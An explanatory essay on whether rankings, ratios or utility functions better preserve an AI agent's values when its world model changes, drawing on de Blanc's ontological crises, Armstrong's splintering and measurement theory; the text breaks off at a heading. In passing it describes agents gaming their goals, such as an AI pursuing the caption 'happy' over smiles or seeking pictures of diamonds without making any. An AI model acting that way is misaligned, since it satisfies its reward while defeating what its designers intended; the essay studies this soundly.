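# Do rankings and ratios preserve an agent's values better than utilities when its world model changes?

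## How a change of world model puts an agent's values in question

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. To act well, it needs a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a record of what it wants. Theorists usually write that record as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, though some decision theories attach value to propositions instead.

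A world model's ontology is the set of states, objects and outcomes used to describe the world, and an agent can value only what that ontology contains. Improving the model sometimes changes which outcomes it contains or how they relate to each other. Such a revision is called an ontology shift. After a shift, the agent may still hold values over outcomes that are not in the new model, and those values have to be translated into the new ontology.

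How well an agent's values survive an ontology shift, a change in its world model, may depend on how the agent stored them. A ranking records which outcomes are better, but not by how much. A ratio representation records how many times more valuable one outcome is than another. A cardinal utility function assigns outcomes numbers whose differences are meaningful, so one improvement can count as twice as large as another. The question is whether rankings or ratios preserve values through an ontology shift better than utilities do.

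### The ontological crisis and the translation map

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so its programmers write the utility function in terms of moving atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum description, and the new ontology may contain no reference to them at all. The old utility function still gives a number for every arrangement of atoms, but none of the states that the agent now predicts is an arrangement of atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan until it has resolved it.

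He proposes translating states of the new ontology into states of the old one. Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. The utility function U gives a number to each state in O₀, and a translation map φ takes each state in O₁ to a state in O₀. The composed function U∘φ then gives each new state s′ the utility of the old state it corresponds to, so (U∘φ)(s′) = U(φ(s′)). The map runs from new to old because every new state must have a value, and a map in the other direction could miss some of them.

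Often no single old state is the right counterpart. De Blanc therefore lets φ return a probability distribution over old states, and the value of the new state becomes an average:

(U∘φ)(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summing over the old states s.

Suppose "on target" had a utility of 10 in the old model and "slightly warm" had a utility of 6. If a state in the new model corresponds to "on target" with probability 0.8 and to "slightly warm" with probability 0.2, its utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Calculating this average requires the sizes of the utilities, which a ranking alone does not include.

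De Blanc wants φ, the map between the two models, to depend only on their structure, not on how their states are labeled, and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly identical. He then searches for the map under which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. This search doesn't use the agent's utilities, so two agents with the same pair of models would arrive at the same φ even if one stored a ranking and the other stored utilities. Any advantage of one representation over the other must therefore arise after φ is found. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

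Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, translate between features instead of states. A person's ontology assigns each trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) a list of numbers for how strongly each feature is present. The trajectory's value is the sum of those strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes the feature. An AI system's model may use different features. If a linear map converts them into the person's features, in agreement with what the person believes on seeing the system's behaviour, then the system's model can express every valuation the person might hold. This method also represents values as weighted sums, so it requires them to be numerical.

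Temperature may be an unusually easy concept to carry over to a new world model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when one agent can be certain that a concept in its model is a function of the concepts in another agent's model, whatever that other model looks like. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables, where each agent's variables fully account for the connection between the observations. The first agent can be certain exactly when each observation alone is also enough to work out the concept's value. Temperature qualifies for a gas at equilibrium, because distant portions of the gas all have the same temperature, and once one knows it, the details of one portion give no further information about another. So the agent in de Blanc's story can expect to find temperature again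 in its quantum model, at least for observations on which the two theories agree. It is hard to see how one would prove the same for honour or a flourishing life.

### Kinds of shift

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification, which people treat as one problem, is several problems of unequal difficulty, some about a model's level of detail and others about its physical or social context. When comparing ways of storing values, it helps to sort changes of world model more finely, by how the old outcomes correspond to the new ones.

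- One outcome splits into several. A model that treats all gases alike has a single outcome, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure". A better model has a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.
- Several outcomes merge into one, as when astronomers worked out that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. An agent that had valued them differently now has two candidate values for one thing.
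- Old and new outcomes correspond only with some probability. De Blanc's test case is a corridor of four places that turns out to have five, so that a new place may fall between two old ones.
- New outcomes appear with no counterpart in the old model.
- The outcomes stay the same while the dynamics change, the dynamics being the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A thermostat may find that its heater works more slowly than it had assumed. Its target is the same as before, but the best moment to switch on the heater is not.
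- Several models stay in play, and the agent does not know which is right. De Blanc expected a practical agent to spread its belief over many ontologies, with the utility function translated into all of them before anyone turns the agent on.

A real change of theory usually combines these. The move from classical to quantum physics splits some states, removes others and changes the dynamics.

### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

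In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, puts all such changes on one continuum according to how much they damage a goal. At one end is the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car. At the other end are new theories of physics, which can make it quite unclear what an old goal should now mean.

In Armstrong's formalism, a model has three parts: a set of features F, such as pressure and temperature; a set of environments E, the situations in which the model is supposed to hold; and a probability distribution Q, which predicts some features from others. A second model (F\*, E\*, Q\*) is a refinement of the first if a map q takes some or all of its environments onto the old ones, so that every old environment has at least one new counterpart, and if its predictions, carried back through q, are at least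 as good as the old ones. For example, the van der Waals equation is a refinement of the ideal gas law that adds a feature for the space each gas's molecules occupy, and q drops this feature when it maps the new environments to the old ones.

Suppose the old model has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each environment and serves here as the utility function. A refactoring of R is a reward function R\* for the new model that satisfies R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) wherever q is defined. This matches de Blanc's U∘φ when the map is deterministic, except that q may be undefined for some new environments, and the equation doesn't constrain R\* there.

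That gap is where the trouble starts. Armstrong's example in the interview is an AI that gets its reward from images of people. In the old images every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the text. Score a smile as 1 and its absence as 0, and score the two words in the same way. For any weight α, the function

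R\* = α · (smile) + (1 − α) · (text)

gives 1 to all the old happy images and 0 to all the old sad ones, so every choice of α is a legitimate refactoring. But a smiling face labelled "sad" now scores α, and a glum face labelled "happy" scores 1 − α. With α at 1 the AI cares about faces, and with α at 0 it cares about captions. Armstrong says that a reward function splinters when a refinement leaves it without a unique natural refactoring.

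Storing the goal as a ranking or as ratios would not have prevented this. The ranking "happy images above sad ones" is consistent with every value of α, just as the numbers are, and it doesn't determine the order of the two mixed images. This sort of splintering happens because some information about the goal was never recorded, and none of the three formats can supply it.

The word "natural" in the definition excludes contrived refactorings, such as a reward function that counts every smile except the one in a particular photograph that nobody had seen before the shift. If these refactorings counted, almost any refinement would splinter almost any goal. Armstrong therefore looks for extensions that are simple in the terms of the new model, and treats both naturalness and splintering as matters of degree.

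A concept may have more than one natural extension. In Armstrong's example, the old idea of temperature extends both to the physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the sensation of warmth that neuroscientists study. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps de Blanc's agent find the physicist's quantity, which is the right one if its programmers wanted a region that physicists would measure at 20 degrees. If they wanted a room in which people feel comfortable, the theorem leads the agent to the wrong quantity.

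### What counts as keeping the intended values

An agent's old values can fit several incompatible extensions, so agreement with them is not a sufficient test of success. *how toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* gives the example of a diamond-making agent that has only encountered carbon-12 and then obtains some carbon-13. Its training labelled carbon-12 diamonds good, and labelled other arrangements of carbon-12 and everything made of other elements bad. The agent could count a carbon-13 diamond as a diamond or as foreign matter, and both answers fit everything it learned. Any formula that chooses between them therefore adds a further assumption. The essay suggests looking beyond the narrow goal to the purpose the diamonds serve (a wedding ring, say), the agent's other goals, or what its designers would want its preferences to become.

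Requiring an agent's values to be consistent does not settle such cases either. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* supposes that people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One person concludes that real warmth never existed and stops caring about it. Another goes on caring, now about moving particles. Both end up with coherent values. The article recommends the second response as a default, on the grounds that if a valued thing turns out to consist of certain parts, those parts inherit its value. It presents this as a norm that appeals to people who are still undecided, and grants that someone committed to the first response would have no reason to change their mind.

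The better test of whether an agent keeps its intended values through an ontology shift is whether its choices agree with those its designers would endorse if they too understood the new model. The AI that pursues the caption "happy" fails this test, even though it reproduces every reward it ever received. An agent that multiplies all its utilities by ten and adds three passes, because its choices stay the same. The test applies equally to rankings, ratios and utility functions, since each can be checked for what it would lead the agent to choose and where it would leave the choice open.

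The criterion's weakness is that it relies on the designers' views, which may be unsettled. The explanatory article *ontology identification* compares the question of how to treat unfamiliar carbon isotopes with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. If we describe persons as assemblies of cognitive abilities, a chimpanzee has some of those abilities and lacks others, and people who agree about all the facts may still disagree about how much to care about it. When the designers have no settled view, the criterion doesn't determine an answer, so an agent that picks one of the defensible answers has not failed it.

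### Whether agents ever abandon an ontology

One objection is that the crisis is a product of de Blanc's set-up, in which the agent jumps from one ontology to another. If programmers write an agent's prior (its initial probabilities over hypotheses) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never give that ontology up. Whatever it observes, it will look for the best explanation among the hypotheses it started with, and its utility function will apply to that explanation without translation.

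A fixed ontology does prevent the crisis in the formal sense, but it still fails the test of choices. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, which has unlimited computing power, wants diamonds, and can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that they come from an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. It then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Its utility function hasn't changed, but it no longer cares about any diamond that its designers could recognise.

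One could also define utility over the agent's percepts, since the set of possible percepts stays the same whenever its world model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds, for example, can arrange to be shown pictures without producing any diamonds.

In practice, agents do not start with a complete list of hypotheses; they learn their models and replace them. *Ontology identification* predicts that the problem will arise well before any discovery in physics, as soon as a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a small-scale example, an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent writes its world model as a program and revises it as it plays. When it observes a reward or revises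 its idea of the goal, one component converts a description of the goal in ordinary language into a new set of yes-or-no conditions on the objects in view. The agent therefore keeps its goal as a verbal description and works out again what that description requires. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, reports that no current system can simultaneously revise itself quickly from evidence, keep its earlier abilities, and trace each change to its source.

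### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would express one agent's values as a ranking, as ratios and as utilities, change the agent's world model, and count how often each version chooses as its designers would. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest studies compare representations while the world model stays fixed. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that training on cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another, matched human preferences more closely than training on comparisons that record only which answer is better, because it prioritised the most important corrections. In the paper's example, a model loses on two of three prompts but is still better overall because it corrects a critical medical error on the third. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an advantage for ordinal rewards on CartPole,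 a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Q-learning, a standard learning method, found good behaviour more reliably there from ordered reward categories than from numerical rewards.

These results favour opposite formats, and neither learner had to translate its values into a new ontology. The evidence for any of the three representations therefore comes from formal results about what each preserves under a given translation map, and from related experiments with learning systems, people and animals.

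## What rankings, ratios and utilities each record

If an agent's records give one outcome a 10 and another a 5, the first might be twice as good, five points better, or simply better. Which is true depends on the facts about the agent that the numbers represent. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, provides a way to find out.

### Scale types

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing any use the scale had. The more changes a scale allows, the less its numbers record. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, developed this method in response to a dispute in a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Its 19 members had debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and they ended about as far apart as they had started. Stevens thought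 their disagreement was about what "measurement" means.

An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the numbers in order. Geologists grade minerals for hardness from 1 to 10, and they could square every grade without losing anything, because the grades record only which minerals are harder. The difference in hardness between grades 3 and 4 may be larger or smaller than the difference between grades 8 and 9. Medians make sense on an ordinal scale because the same mineral stays in the middle of the list after any such change, but averages don't make sense.

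An interval scale also records the relative sizes of the differences between values. It allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees.

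A ratio scale has a natural zero, and the only harmless change is to multiply every number by the same positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Length, weight, duration and temperature in kelvins all have ratio scales. On these scales, it makes sense to say that one thing is twice another. Stevens later used the name "absolute" for scales that have a natural unit as well as a natural zero, where no change is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives counts and probabilities as examples.

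In 1971 David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave this scheme a mathematical basis in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*. They treated a scale as a mapping from things and the observable relations among them to numbers and the relations among numbers. For instance, "longer than" among rods becomes "greater than" among lengths. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe two problems for any such scale: showing that a faithful mapping exists, given the relations observed, and finding which other mappings would be equally faithful, which determines the scale's type.

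The difference between an ordinal and an interval scale for an agent's values matters when chance is involved, because a ranking of outcomes may not determine which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a safe gamble, with an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and a risky one, with an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The safe gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the scores record only a ranking, the 5 can be replaced with a 10, and the risky gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

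### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Having an agent rank such gambles too shows how it weighs them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a ranking of gambles, or lotteries, yields an interval scale for outcomes if it meets four conditions. Below, A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
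- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent faces each of them with probability p and the same alternative C otherwise.

An agent's ranking meets all four conditions exactly when some function u, which gives every outcome a number, reproduces the ranking through expected utility:

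EU(L) = Σ p(O) · u(O), summing over the outcomes O that lottery L can produce.

The function is unique up to positive affine transformation. If u reproduces the ranking in this way, then so does v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. This is because the only free choices in building u are the values of the worst and best outcomes, which can be set to 0 and 1. The utility of each outcome in between is then the probability p at which the agent considers it exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

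Consider again the agent that keeps a region at a set temperature, with a utility of 10 for "on target" and 6 for "slightly warm", and let "far too hot" have a utility of 0. Dividing by ten gives 1, 0.6 and 0. Multiplying by ten and adding three gives 103, 63 and 3. All of these describe the same agent, and they agree that

(u(slightly warm) − u(far too hot)) / (u(on target) − u(far too hot)) = 0.6.

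This 0.6 means that the agent is indifferent between a slightly warm region for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of hitting the target and a 40% chance of far too much heat. The utilities record only this indifference and the order of the three outcomes.

Cardinal utility is therefore already comparative, because it summarizes a ranking of outcomes and lotteries. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no absolute component, so replacing them with comparisons can't protect an agent's values by removing one.

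The summary can also leave things out, because some rankings of lotteries break the four conditions. Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, a person draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400, with nothing on the rest. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets too, and no utility function over sums of money can reproduce both of the preferences people actually report. Critics also dispute continuity, because many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, although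 they would presumably accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 note. If an agent has preferences like these, its ranking of lotteries records more than any utility function can.

### Differences, zeros and fixed units

Besides using lotteries, one can learn how much better one outcome is than another by asking directly. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) describe a young doctor who rates five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These numbers are meant to rank the moves between cities as well as the cities themselves, so going from Boston to San Francisco (a gain of 40) is a bigger improvement than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago (a gain of 15). Only positive affine transformations preserve both rankings, so the result is again an interval scale.

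Some economists doubt that comparisons of preference strength mean anything. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare the strengths of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. Unlike a comparison between lotteries, a comparison between improvements doesn't describe a choice that somebody could face.

Another difficulty is that one ranking can fit several accounts of how large the differences between options are. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a number that depends on how much the person can consume. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum but keeps lives in the same order. If quality ranges from 0.2 to 1, the halfway point of the improvement is 0.6 in the product and about 0.45 in the sum. A person asked for the halfway point would naturally answer 0.6,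 and an analyst who puts that answer into a sum may rank lives in the wrong order.

De Blanc's averaging requires the differences that govern the agent's choices between lotteries. Differences collected by asking about improvements may not match these, so an agent that stores differences should also store how they were obtained.

Saying that one outcome is *twice as good* as another also requires a zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most attempts to measure preferences stop at an interval scale. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is an exception. It needs a natural zero point. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation.

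With "far too hot" as the zero, "on target" is 10/6, or about 1.67, times as valuable as "slightly warm". If the zero is an outcome ten points lower, the factor falls to 20/16, or 1.25, but the agent's choices between lotteries don't change. A ratio from a zero is thus a ratio of two differences that share a baseline. The baseline adds a distinction between good and bad outcomes, which a ranking or a cardinal utility function lacks because it only compares outcomes with each other.

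A fixed unit matters only when something outside the utility function refers to the numbers. Suppose programmers tell the agent to stop adjusting the heater once its utility reaches 9. If they later divide its utilities by ten without changing this instruction, it will never stop. The same division doesn't change the choices of an agent that simply maximises expected utility.

There are therefore four kinds of record to compare. The last column of the table shows how many independent numbers each one holds for n outcomes, assuming the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

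| Record | Alterations that lose nothing | A statement that stays meaningful | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Any that keep the order | "On target" is better than "slightly warm" | None, only an order |
| Ratios of differences (cardinal utility) | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | "Slightly warm" is 60% of the way from "far too hot" to "on target" | n − 2 |
| Ratios from a zero | Multiplying by a positive number | "On target" is 1.67 times as valuable as "slightly warm" | n − 1 |
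| Numbers with a fixed unit | None | "On target" is worth exactly 10 | n |

With a thousand outcomes, the last three records hold 998, 999 and 1,000 numbers, so they differ much less from one another than from a ranking, which gives only the order of the outcomes.

### What noisy comparisons reveal

Even that gap can close if the comparisons are noisy. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and they waver more when two options are close in value. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to turn pairwise comparisons into scores, makes this precise. The probability that someone chooses A over B is

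P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If the two scores are equal, each option wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88% of the time. So if A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. The model infers the sizes of these differences from how often people disagreed with each other or with themselves, because nobody said how much better one option was than another. This is why theorems about what can be learned about rewards from comparisons depend on whether the comparisons contain noise.

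Adding a constant to every score leaves the win rates unchanged, but doubling every score raises a 73% win rate to 88%. Differences between scores are measured in units of the noise.

That unit can be unstable. Luce and Suppes trace the approach to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that a stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, scattered around an average. The probability of judging y greater than x is then the probability that y's impression exceeds x's. From that probability and the width of the scatter, one can calculate the distance between the averages. But the scatter depends on the experiment. When researchers asked people to identify which of several stimuli they had just received, the scatter for a given stimulus was about three times as wide with seven possible stimuli as with two. The unit thus depended on what else the experimenters might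 have presented, which is a problem if the agent's list of outcomes is about to change.

Win rates can also reflect how easy a comparison is instead of how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would choose five dollars over one dollar every time. No finite difference between scores produces a win rate of 100%, so the model puts the scores of the two sums very far apart, though few people would say the extra four dollars matters much to them.

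### Relative value functions

Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) has proposed a format that stores ratios directly. A relative value function is code that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for how many times as valuable the first is as the second.

Direct ratios address a weakness of lists that express everything in one unit. Suppose someone estimates that one dollar is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and that five dollars are worth between 0.005 and 500. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they imply about a one-in-three chance that one dollar is worth more than five. Almost all of the uncertainty is about how money converts into health, which affects both sums in the same way. The list leaves out this connection, but a direct ratio includes it by stating that five dollars are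 worth perhaps 4.8 to 5 times as much as one.

QURI's example is a table of such ratios for $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. The larger risk is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as the smaller. The exchange rate between dollars and risks is far less certain, since the smaller risk is as bad as losing anywhere from $10 to $100,000. Using dollars as the only unit keeps just one row of the table, which gives a very wide range for each risk and doesn't show that the dollar values of the two risks rise and fall together.

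One online commenter objected that any consistent table reduces to one row anyway. If R is the reference item, then

v(A)/v(B) = [v(A)/v(R)] / [v(B)/v(R)],

so every other entry follows by division. Gooen replied that this works only if the row also includes the correlations between its entries. Keeping them is difficult, and people who write lists in a single unit almost never do it. Without them, the division gives a much wider range than it should.

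Gooen's reply is correct about practice, but it also shows that the advantage comes from having a joint probability distribution, which specifies how the uncertain values vary together, rather than from using ratios. An agent can keep a joint distribution for utilities just as well. QURI's sample code comes close to doing this. It sets the value of a dollar at 1, defines five dollars as a multiple of that, values the smaller risk in dollars through an uncertain conversion, and defines the larger risk as a multiple of the smaller. This puts every value in one unit and keeps all the correlations.

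These ratios are also closer to ordinary utilities than they look. The "value" of five dollars is the utility of the world with the money minus the utility of the world without it. QURI accepts that one cannot put a value on a presidential candidate in isolation, only on electing that candidate instead of another. When two such differences are measured from the same starting point, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function already records their ratio.

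Storing ratios may still be more convenient for an agent that expects its world model to change. If it learns it was wrong about how money compares with risks to life, it can correct that one conversion and keep the ratios between different sums of money and between different risks. QURI observes that people may similarly disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war but agree on which of two climate projects is better, and by how much.

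Ratios also have drawbacks. They fail when an item might be worth nothing, because dividing by zero is undefined. Under some methods of turning ratio tables into scores, adding a third item can reverse the order of the first two. A ratio alone also does not record whether the items are good or bad. In an example from QURI, two people agree on the ratio between the values of two projects that promote lab-grown meat, but one suspects that both projects do harm because of their effects on insects. The two people would store the same ratio but rank the projects in opposite orders. QURI's remedy is to store a joint distribution over the two values, including their signs, in which only the common scale is arbitrary.

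QURI had earlier tested how well people can supply such ratios. Six researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 research documents. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

The researchers' ratios were often inconsistent when multiplied together. One researcher's comparisons between neighbouring documents were 2, 100 and 2, which implies that the document at the top of the chain was worth 400 times the one at the bottom. When he compared those two directly in the app, he said 33. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, but the ratio between two of his documents was still 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another. The range from the least to the most valuable document was 5.1 orders of magnitude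 (factors of ten) for one researcher and 12.6 for another, with an average of 7.6.

The six orderings were much more alike than the ratios. This is only modest evidence that people can fill in rankings reliably, because the app's sorting method ruled out circular preferences, so each person's ranking was bound to look coherent. The participants also had little time, and some were unsure what "value" meant. A huge ratio is not always a mistake, either. One commenter defended a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence* by arguing that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue a thousand times less important, and contained a thousand times fewer new points.

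### Changing the numbers and changing the outcomes

Philosophers have a related dispute about physical quantities. In Sider's terms (*Comparativism versus Absolutism*), absolutists hold that facts such as "x has 5 kg mass" are more fundamental than facts such as "x is more massive than y", and comparativists hold the opposite. If every mass in the universe doubled, all the mass ratios would stay the same. A comparativist would therefore say that nothing fundamental had changed, while an absolutist would say that every object had changed.

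*The squared mass ratios puzzle for comparativism* (2025) offers a new argument for absolutism. Jacobs (2023), in *Comparativist Theories or Conspiracy Theories*, argues that comparativism turns the success of physics into a kind of conspiracy. Physical theories that posit absolute masses work very well, so if only mass ratios exist, those ratios happen to behave just as if there were absolute masses.

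Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, so von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities fit the comparativist view. But comparativists and absolutists disagree about which facts are fundamental, and that dispute doesn't settle how an agent should store its values. For example, an absolutist about mass can record masses in pounds, in kilograms, or as multiples of a brick's mass.

The distinction Nebel draws in *Utils and Shmutils* between numbers and the quantities they measure is more useful here. Some theorists have used the idea that no scale of well-being is special to derive strict limits on theories of distributive justice and population ethics. Nebel accepts the idea but thinks these theorists made the simple mistake of applying the theories to numbers, such as 1 and 2, instead of quantities, such as 1 util and 2 utils. Switching from utils to another unit changes everyone's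 number without changing how well off they are. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* goes further and replaces numerical utilities with the properties they are supposed to represent.

Rescaling changes the numbers assigned to outcomes, while an ontology shift changes the outcomes themselves. Rescaling replaces the utility function U with f∘U, where f acts on the number U assigns to each outcome. De Blanc's U∘φ instead uses a map φ to translate each outcome before U assigns it a number. A record that is unchanged by f therefore may or may not still be usable after an ontology shift.

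The theory of scale types does not fill this gap. Narens and Luce (1986) define a scale's type by the symmetries of the structure it measures, which are the mappings of the structure onto itself that preserve all its relations. But after an ontology shift, the agent has a different structure with different outcomes.

In the example of the morning star and the evening star, suppose the agent values a visit to the first twice as highly as a visit to the second. The ratio is 2 whatever unit the agent uses. When the agent learns that both are Venus, the ratio must be 1, because a visit to one is a visit to the other. A stored ranking would also be wrong, since it would place a visit to Venus above the same visit.

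## When outcomes split, merge or correspond only by chance

The easiest ontology shift is one in which every new outcome has exactly one old counterpart. Suppose an agent that fills tanks values "a litre of gas" above "an empty tank", and then adopts a model that distinguishes nitrogen, oxygen and chlorine. The translation map φ takes each of the three new outcomes to the old litre of gas. Whatever format the agent uses, it can look up the old counterparts of two new outcomes s′ and t′ and copy the record:

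- Ranking: s′ is better than t′ exactly when φ(s′) is better than φ(t′).
- Ratios: s′ is as many times more valuable than t′ as φ(s′) is than φ(t′).
- Utilities: s′ gets the number U(φ(s′)).

All three formats survive this equally well, but each treats the three gases as tied. If the tank belongs to a diver, that mistake is deadly. As with splintering, no format can prevent it. The agent could mark the order of the gases as unsettled, but it could do so as easily with utilities as with ranks.

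Ties of this kind do more harm when the old outcomes lay along a line. Suppose a robot believes it can stand at positions 0 to 9 and gives position x a utility of x, so it heads for position 9. Its world model is then replaced by a finer one with positions 0 to 99. If each new position corresponds to the old position that contains it, positions 90 to 99 all get a utility of 9, and the robot has no reason to go past 90. One critic of de Blanc's method compared these steps in utility to aliasing, the distortion that appears when a signal is sampled too coarsely. The critic thought the robot would want a smooth slope, such as x/10. To get one, it would need what the critic called meta-preferences, which are prior judgements about what a utility function should look like (smooth, say, or simple).

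De Blanc's φ can return probabilities, which answers this criticism. If φ stretches the old line evenly over the new one, each new position corresponds to a mixture of the two nearest old positions, and position x gets a utility of x/11. Position 15, for example, corresponds to old position 1 with probability 7/11 and to old position 2 with probability 4/11, so it is worth 1.36. The steps disappear, and only position 99 gets the full 9. This helps a ranking too, because each position has a better mixture than the one before it. But this shows only that a smooth map exists, not that de Blanc's method would choose it. His one worked example suggests that the method would smooth the steps only in part.

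### From four squares to five

In that example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

Each model is a set of probability tables. For each action x, the table Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any square to any other, and the table A gives the chance of each observation in each square. De Blanc looks for two maps at once: φ, from the five-square model to the four-square one, and a map in the other direction that he calls φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly. To test a pair of maps, one takes a square in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of a step there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly.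 The same should hold with the two models exchanged, and the observations should match as well. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the squares. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms. That must be a slip, since the tables would then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and his description in words gives the form above.)

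His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It got stuck at several answers, and the best of ten runs gave the correspondences below. The last column shows the new squares' utilities if the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 9 and 10.

| New square | Old counterpart | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Square 2 with probability 0.503, square 3 with probability 0.496 | 4.97 |
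| 4 | Square 3 | 9 |
| 5 | Square 4 | 10 |

The new middle square is two steps from both ends, unlike any old square. Old square 2 was one step from the left end and two from the right, and old square 3 was the other way round, so the middle square is matched about equally to both. Its utility is 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 9, or about 4.97.

De Blanc's own agent wanted only to stand at the right end, which had a utility of 1, while every other square had 0. The translation gave the new right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope. This result can't show that one format is better than another, because a mixture of two worthless squares is worthless however the agent stores its values.

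The map is also relevant to the aliasing criticism. If the old utilities were evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, whereas an even stretch would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The fitted map avoids ties but still spaces the new utilities unevenly.

This shift preserves a ranking too. The middle square is a mixture of old squares 2 and 3, so it ranks between them whatever their utilities are, and the five new squares have a definite order. But the ranking can't determine where the middle square's utility lies between those of its neighbours.

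### What a ranking can still decide

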